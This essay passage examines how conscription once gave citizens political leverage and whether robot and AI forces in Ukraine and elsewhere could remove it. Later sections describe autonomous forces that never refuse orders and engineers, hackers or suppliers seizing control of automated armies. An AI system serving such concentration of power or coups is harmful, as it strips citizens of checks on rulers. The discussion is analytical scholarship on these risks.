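Comparing places within one country avoids some of these difficulties. The whole of Britain shared the war debt, but some areas lost far more men than others. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, matched dead soldiers' home addresses to parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales, then divided the deaths by an estimate of how many local men were liable for conscription. For each extra percentage point in this death rate, left-wing parties won about 0.4 to 0.5 points more of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from these constituencies were also slightly more likely than others in their party to vote for progressive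 taxes. The effect was clearest among Conservatives, who cast about 5 percent more such votes for each extra point.

The fighting had stopped before the first of these elections, in December 1918, and most soldiers had gone home long before the second, in 1922. The link was strongest in 1923, when voters no longer had any wartime service to withhold. A sense of unfairness therefore explains the result better than wartime bargaining does, and the result suggests that the vote gave that feeling force. The main doubt is that industrial areas may have lost more men and would have moved left regardless of those losses. Tchaouchev adjusts for local occupations and for the Conservative vote in 1910, but he cannot adjust well for earlier Labour support because Labour contested so few seats that year. He also accepts that debt probably influenced tax policy. He cites research on Germany that linked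 local war deaths to support for the extreme right, so wartime losses do not always lead voters to demand taxes on the rich.

### Why mass armies came and went

If mass war raised taxes on the rich, it matters why mass armies appeared when they did and later shrank. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) attribute their rise mainly to transport and communications. Before railways, armies fed themselves largely from the land they crossed, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry huge numbers of soldiers and the food and ammunition they needed, and the telegraph allowed generals to command such large forces. In the late twentieth century, missiles and guided bombs made accurate long-range strikes possible, which made massed troops less useful and more vulnerable.

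Onorato and colleagues collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and studied the 443 country-years in which one of these powers was at war. They compared each country's mobilization rate before and after three dates, including 1859, when France became the first country to make significant use of railways in a war, and 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became practical. The rate was 2.1 percentage points higher after 1859, a large increase given that the eighteenth-century average was 1.6 percent. It was 2 points lower after 1970.

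The third date, 1789, the year of the French Revolution, made no detectable difference across the great powers. Even in France, the revolutionary army of 1794 was only 2.7 percent of the population, compared with more than 15 percent in the world wars. The revolutionaries may have invented the idea of a nation in arms, but they could not supply an army as large as those of 1914.

The evidence on railways is fairly strong. Countries with more track mobilized more people, and this mostly held when Onorato and colleagues excluded both world wars. They are more cautious about precision weapons. The great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and lower mobilization disappeared when the world wars were excluded. Cruise missiles also arrived alongside other new weapons, including nuclear ones, and France never faced a late twentieth-century war that required a mass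 army.

Two further results cast doubt on the role of precision weapons. Onorato and colleagues used a statistical method to find the turning points in Britain's army size, and the second came in 1954, long before cruise missiles were effective. Acquiring cruise missiles also did not reliably predict that a country would give up conscription.

They also found that democracies at war mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other governments did, after allowing for wealth, population and technology. Causation may therefore run from political rights to large armies as well as the other way. People who have a say in government may be more willing to fight for it. Rulers may also extend the vote because they expect it to produce soldiers, as the exchange argument predicts. We cannot distinguish these possibilities using only a correlation between mass armies and democracy.

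### What happened after the draft ended

If citizens kept their political power only because the state could conscript them, they should have begun to lose it when conscription stopped. The table gives a rough test of this. The dates for Britain and the United States come from Onorato and colleagues. The French date is when the last conscripts left the army. Germany suspended its draft without abolishing it.

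| Country | End of the draft | Top rate of income tax | Right to vote after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1960 | About 89% in 1960, 60% in 1979, 40% in 1988 | Wider: voting age fell from 21 to 18 in 1969 |
| United States | 1973 | 70% in 1973, 50% in 1982, 28% in 1988 | No general narrowing |
| France | 2001 | About 53% in 2001, 40% in 2006, 45% in 2012 | No general narrowing |
| Germany | 2011 | 53% in 1999, 42% in 2005, 45% from 2007 | Slightly wider: people under full legal guardianship gained the vote in 2019 |

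None of the four countries took the vote away from a large group of citizens. Americans still argue over voter identification and laws that bar people with criminal convictions from voting, but those disputes are not about whether ordinary citizens should have the vote.

Top tax rates did fall, but the cuts did not closely follow changes in the draft. Britain still charged 83 percent on the highest earnings in 1978, eighteen years after it stopped calling men up. Germany made its largest cuts while it was still conscripting. Sweden abolished its inheritance tax in 2004, six years before it suspended conscription. (The French figures exaggerate the fall, because the 2006 reform also removed an allowance that had reduced taxable income.) Scheve and Stasavage would not expect the rates to follow the draft closely. In their account, the compensatory argument depends on mass sacrifice in war,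 and people sacrifice much less under a peacetime draft.

Governments may also have cut top tax rates because they feared that high taxes would slow growth or drive money abroad. Scheve and Stasavage found no sign that slower growth led to lower top rates, or that countries cut them when they let capital move freely across borders. They admit that the effect of rich people moving abroad is harder to measure. The Cato Institute's reviewer thinks they dismiss the economic arguments too quickly.

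The vote may have survived for several reasons too. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that an elite cannot take back power it has handed over, and these four countries are consistent with that. Established parties, courts and regular elections make it hard to take the vote away from people who already have it. The end of the draft may itself have reflected citizens' power, since the governments that ended it had to face voters, many of whom disliked compulsory service.

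These states also still needed their citizens' work and taxes. In the countries that Scheve and Stasavage studied, government revenue rose from an average of 9 percent of national income in 1900 to 20 percent in 1950 and 43 percent by the end of the century. Much of that money came from ordinary earners. In the United States, 7 percent of the labour force paid federal income tax in 1939 and 66 percent did in 1944, and it remained a mass tax after the war. Workers could still strike, and governments still relied on most people to pay what they owed. The four countries therefore show that democracy can survive the end of conscription, but not whether it would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens' work and taxes.

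## Would robot and AI forces take away the leverage that remains?

Ukraine offers the best current evidence of how far machines can replace soldiers on the ground. Ukrainian ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* reported a battalion commander's estimate that robots handled about 80% of frontline logistics for one formation, the Third Army Corps.

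Combat is still a small part of what Ukraine's ground robots do. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that supply and evacuation made up about 19 of every 20 robot tasks in one assault brigade, and combat only 2 percent. Robots captured a Russian position in the spring, but RAND expects them to support infantry for now, because they cross broken ground badly and jamming can cut their control links (*Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, 2026). *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones beat an all-robot assault near Lyman that autumn. The figure of 28 comes from Russian sources. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says soldiers still have to clear trenches and hold ground.

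People also still control most of the machines. Bidochko cites a robotics executive's estimate that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous, and she writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator. Driving is becoming more automatic, but following a mapped route is much easier than deciding whom to attack. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes a robot that drove itself almost 20 kilometres along a route troops had scanned, while its crew watched for mines and drones. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports a longer mission of the same kind.

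Several European states have moved back towards conscription. Sweden revived its draft in 2017, and in 2024 Ukraine lowered the age at which it can mobilize men from 27 to 25. Since January 2026, Germany has required men to complete a questionnaire about military service when they turn 18, and its parliament can vote for compulsory service if too few volunteer. But Germany's target of about 260,000 active soldiers by the mid-2030s is roughly 0.3 percent of its population, far below the 2 percent that Londoño Vélez used to define mass mobilization.

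Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is one of the main reasons it is building robots so quickly. Citizens could lose leverage this way, since a government that struggles to recruit people has more reason to find substitutes for them.

### Three possible losses

Writers who expect automation to weaken ordinary people usually give one or more of three reasons: rulers might no longer need citizens to fight foreign enemies, rulers might no longer depend on soldiers who could refuse to fire on civilians, and armed citizens might no longer be able to resist their rulers.

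The historian Harold James made the argument about foreign wars in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. He accepts the exchange argument for the two world wars and adds that, as technology takes over the fighting, "power is moving away from the people again". He points out that Vladimir Putin has relied on mercenaries, prisoners and men from outlying regions to fight in Ukraine, which spares the residents of Moscow and St Petersburg. Rulers can therefore avoid depending on politically important citizens even without robots.

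In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with the police and army at home. They argue that states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could remove this need one function at a time. Competition would make this hard to stop, since a state that kept relying on people for defence could fall behind its rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) and the 2026 post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raise the same concern about forces that obey any order.

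*Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (Noah Smith, 2014) is mainly about armed resistance. Smith argues that guns gave ordinary people power because they were cheap and took only weeks to master. Tanks and bombers did not end this, because they cost so much that guerrillas with rifles could outlast the armies that used them. Smith thinks autonomous drones would end it once they became cheaper than infantry at any scale. By then the rich might already have stopped needing other people's labour, and they would have nothing to fear from those people either. In Andreski's terms, military participation would fall while the facility of suppression rose.

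Smith's history is too simple. One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* observes that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, and asks why democracy had not followed. Most European men waited another three or four centuries for the vote. Cheap weapons may have helped them get it, but were not enough on their own.

### If rulers need fewer soldiers

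Ticchi and Vindigni's condition for when a conscript will fight also applies to automation, though they did not write about robots. In the earlier invented example, fighting cost the conscript 9, and a promise of money that he valued at 12 was not enough to make him fight. If he instead steers a robot from a shelter and his cost falls to 4, benefits worth about 9 are enough, so the same promise will make him fight.

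Better supervision would further reduce what an undemocratic elite must offer people to fight for it. Ukraine already has a system that verifies completed robot missions, according to Bidochko, and such records should make operators who shirk easier to catch. The elite might therefore stop needing to offer the vote well before machines replaced its last soldier. If machines could win the war alone, it would have no military reason to offer its citizens anything.

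This inference applies only to countries where an elite still holds power. It cannot be extended to existing democracies because, in the model, the vote is permanent once granted.

The usual reply is that robot forces still need operators, mechanics, engineers and factory workers. More than 200 manufacturers supply Ukraine's ground robots alone. Another commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thinks skilled drone operators could have more leverage than conscripts ever did. On this view, political rights come when the best fighters are a trained class, large enough that rulers need a vote to find out what its members want and educated enough to organize. Drone warfare rewards initiative, so a state would have to win these people's loyalty.

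The operators may be too few to preserve leverage for citizens in general. Ukraine's August figure works out to about 810 ground-robot missions a day, which suggests that the crews number in the thousands. Aerial drones need many more people, but still a small part of the population. A small group of specialists can bargain for pay and status without gaining anything for anyone else, as mounted warriors did in Andreski's account. Bidochko expects large fleets to need software that lets one person supervise several machines, which would shrink the group further.

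Citizens of a democracy would still have leverage through elections, strikes and the taxes they pay, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken several of these at once. If AI replaced most workers, strikes would do little damage and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on AI replacing most workers, not only soldiers. Automating the armed forces alone would not remove citizens' leverage as taxpayers, as long as governments depend on taxing what most people earn.

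### Soldiers who refuse

Human security forces restrain a government in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A government can't badly mistreat the part of the population that its soldiers and police come from, and those soldiers and police can refuse orders.

Soldiers who refused orders have sometimes changed history. The mutiny that helped bring down the tsar in 1917 began after officers ordered soldiers in Petrograd to fire on crowds. But one refusal is rarely enough. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so his superiors replaced him and the army carried out the crackdown. Rulers have also chosen enforcers who are less likely to refuse. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions the old practice of recruiting them from a different ethnic group than the people they police, and suggests that autonomous weapons would have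 the same effect on a much larger scale.

An operator can still refuse to fire a remote-controlled weapon. Autonomous weapons would remove that possibility, though some people would still have to command, program and repair them. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that this would greatly change the position of a dictator, who now depends on supporters able to abandon or overthrow him. They also think that automated forces could make coups more likely, because a hacker, an insider or the company that built the system might seize control of it. A ruler would then have to worry about compromised software instead of disloyal troops. This would do little to help citizens, because the few engineers able to take over an army need not share the population's interests.

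### What better weapons have done for autocrats

No historical study can test the effect of forces that never refuse orders, because people have operated nearly every weapon used so far. The closest evidence is about weapons that let a few loyal soldiers overpower a crowd.

Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, recorded when every independent country adopted each of 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010, from muskets to combat helicopters. They counted how many each country had and tested whether better-armed autocracies were less likely to become democracies. A simple comparison could mislead, because a dictator who expects a revolt may buy more weapons. They therefore predicted each country's weapons from those that other countries had adopted, giving nearby countries more weight, since a dictator's fears should have little effect on what the neighbours buy.

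Hariri and Wingender found that the most advanced arsenals lowered an autocracy's chance of a democratic transition by about 1.3 percentage points a year compared with the least advanced, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023). Over time, this adds up to a large difference. If one autocracy had a 2.6 percent chance each year and another had 1.3 percent (invented figures with the same gap), their chances of becoming democratic within thirty years would be about 55 and 32 percent. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender report that among autocracies with similar incomes, those with above-average weapons were only half as likely to democratize. They argue that modern weapons also weakened the link between conscription and representation by making mass armies obsolete.

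Weapons seem to matter when citizens protest. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, used data on resistance movements since 1900 and found that in less well-armed autocracies, the start of a movement was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of democratization a year later. In better-armed autocracies, the association was too small to distinguish from zero. These results are correlations, and the gap between the two groups appeared mostly before the Second World War and after 1989, so the relationship may have been different during the Cold War.

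In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) independently reran Hariri and Wingender's 2023 analysis, gave older technologies less weight, and left out one country, decade or region at a time. The main estimates barely changed. Sen and colleagues were less sure about predicting a country's weapons from its neighbours', which works only if the neighbours' weapons affect the country's politics solely through its own arsenal. Hariri and Wingender had found no sign that their predictor was related to income, trade or war. Sen and colleagues did find such relationships when they calculated the odds of a chance result differently, but they used a shortcut because the full test would have taken about ten days to run. Their result therefore raises some doubt about cause but does not refute the findings.

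The study is good evidence that better weapons help autocrats survive. It is much weaker evidence about established democracies, because it measured whether autocracies became democratic, not whether democracies collapsed. Western Europe, the United States and Russia have been among the fastest adopters of new weapons. Many of these countries have remained democracies for generations, so an advanced arsenal is evidently not enough to end free elections.

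Hariri and Wingender also found that advanced weapons protected autocrats from every kind of regime change except military coups, since officers controlled the weapons. Fully autonomous forces might protect rulers from their officers too, so it is risky to extend the result to them. Hariri and Wingender's newer data include armed drones, but only as equipment designed to kill. The data leave out surveillance software, although Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it before a crowd can gather.

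### Does holding territory still require consent?

Several commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* doubt that robots could control an unwilling population. In the most developed version of this objection, defeating an army is easier than ruling the population afterward. Robots may kill more efficiently than riflemen, but they are no better at persuading people that a government is legitimate. A modern economy produces little for a ruler whom most people refuse to obey, and insurgents can make occupation ruinously expensive.

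A second commenter replied that a ruler who wanted only mines and other resources, and had robots to work them, would not need to persuade anyone. The first answered that no practical number of machines could protect the mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel it. A third thought the real disagreement was over whether a ruler would be willing to do that. Another suggested that invaders often want only to destroy an enemy's weapons and factories, and so don't need to occupy the country. That is true of some wars, but it matters little for citizens' leverage over their own government, which has to keep ruling them.

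These arguments come from anonymous commenters and have little systematic evidence behind them. Still, they help explain why a ruler's need for consent depends on where the country's wealth comes from. If most of it comes from people's skilled work, they can do great damage by refusing to work, and killing them would destroy what the ruler wants. They have much less protection if it comes from an automated mine that they only live beside.

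### Could suppliers gain the leverage that soldiers lose?

If armies come to depend on software, the companies that provide it might be able to set conditions, as soldiers once did. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried this by seeking assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

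The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government thus treated the source of Anthropic's leverage as a reason to exclude the company. The law is not settled, because a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different statute unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech.

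A supplier's leverage also depends on how easily the state can buy elsewhere. Ukrainian robot crews switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, aerial relays and the satellite service Starlink, so losing one link does not necessarily stop them. Several companies sell advanced AI, which limits what any one of them can demand. A government could also replace any individual conscript, but it had no other population from which to replace them all.

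Even a supplier that the government could not replace would be a poor substitute for an army of citizens. Limits on domestic surveillance would have benefited the public, but the public had no part in the negotiations. Another company could ask for lower taxes or weaker regulation instead.

### Voters and the decision to go to war

Automation could also weaken the restraint that voters place on war through their reluctance to support wars in which they might have to fight. *Drafting Support for War* (Horowitz and Levendusky 2011) tested this reluctance with a survey experiment in the United States. It found that people were less willing to support a war if it would involve conscription, and traced the difference to self-interest.

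Ending the draft has already removed some of this restraint, and replacing volunteers with machines might remove more, since voters would no longer see their country's soldiers coming home dead. Horowitz and Levendusky did not test this, and voters could still object to a war because of its cost, the people it killed abroad or the risk of retaliation. If using robots does weaken the restraint, governments could find it easier to go to war even though everyone kept the right to vote.
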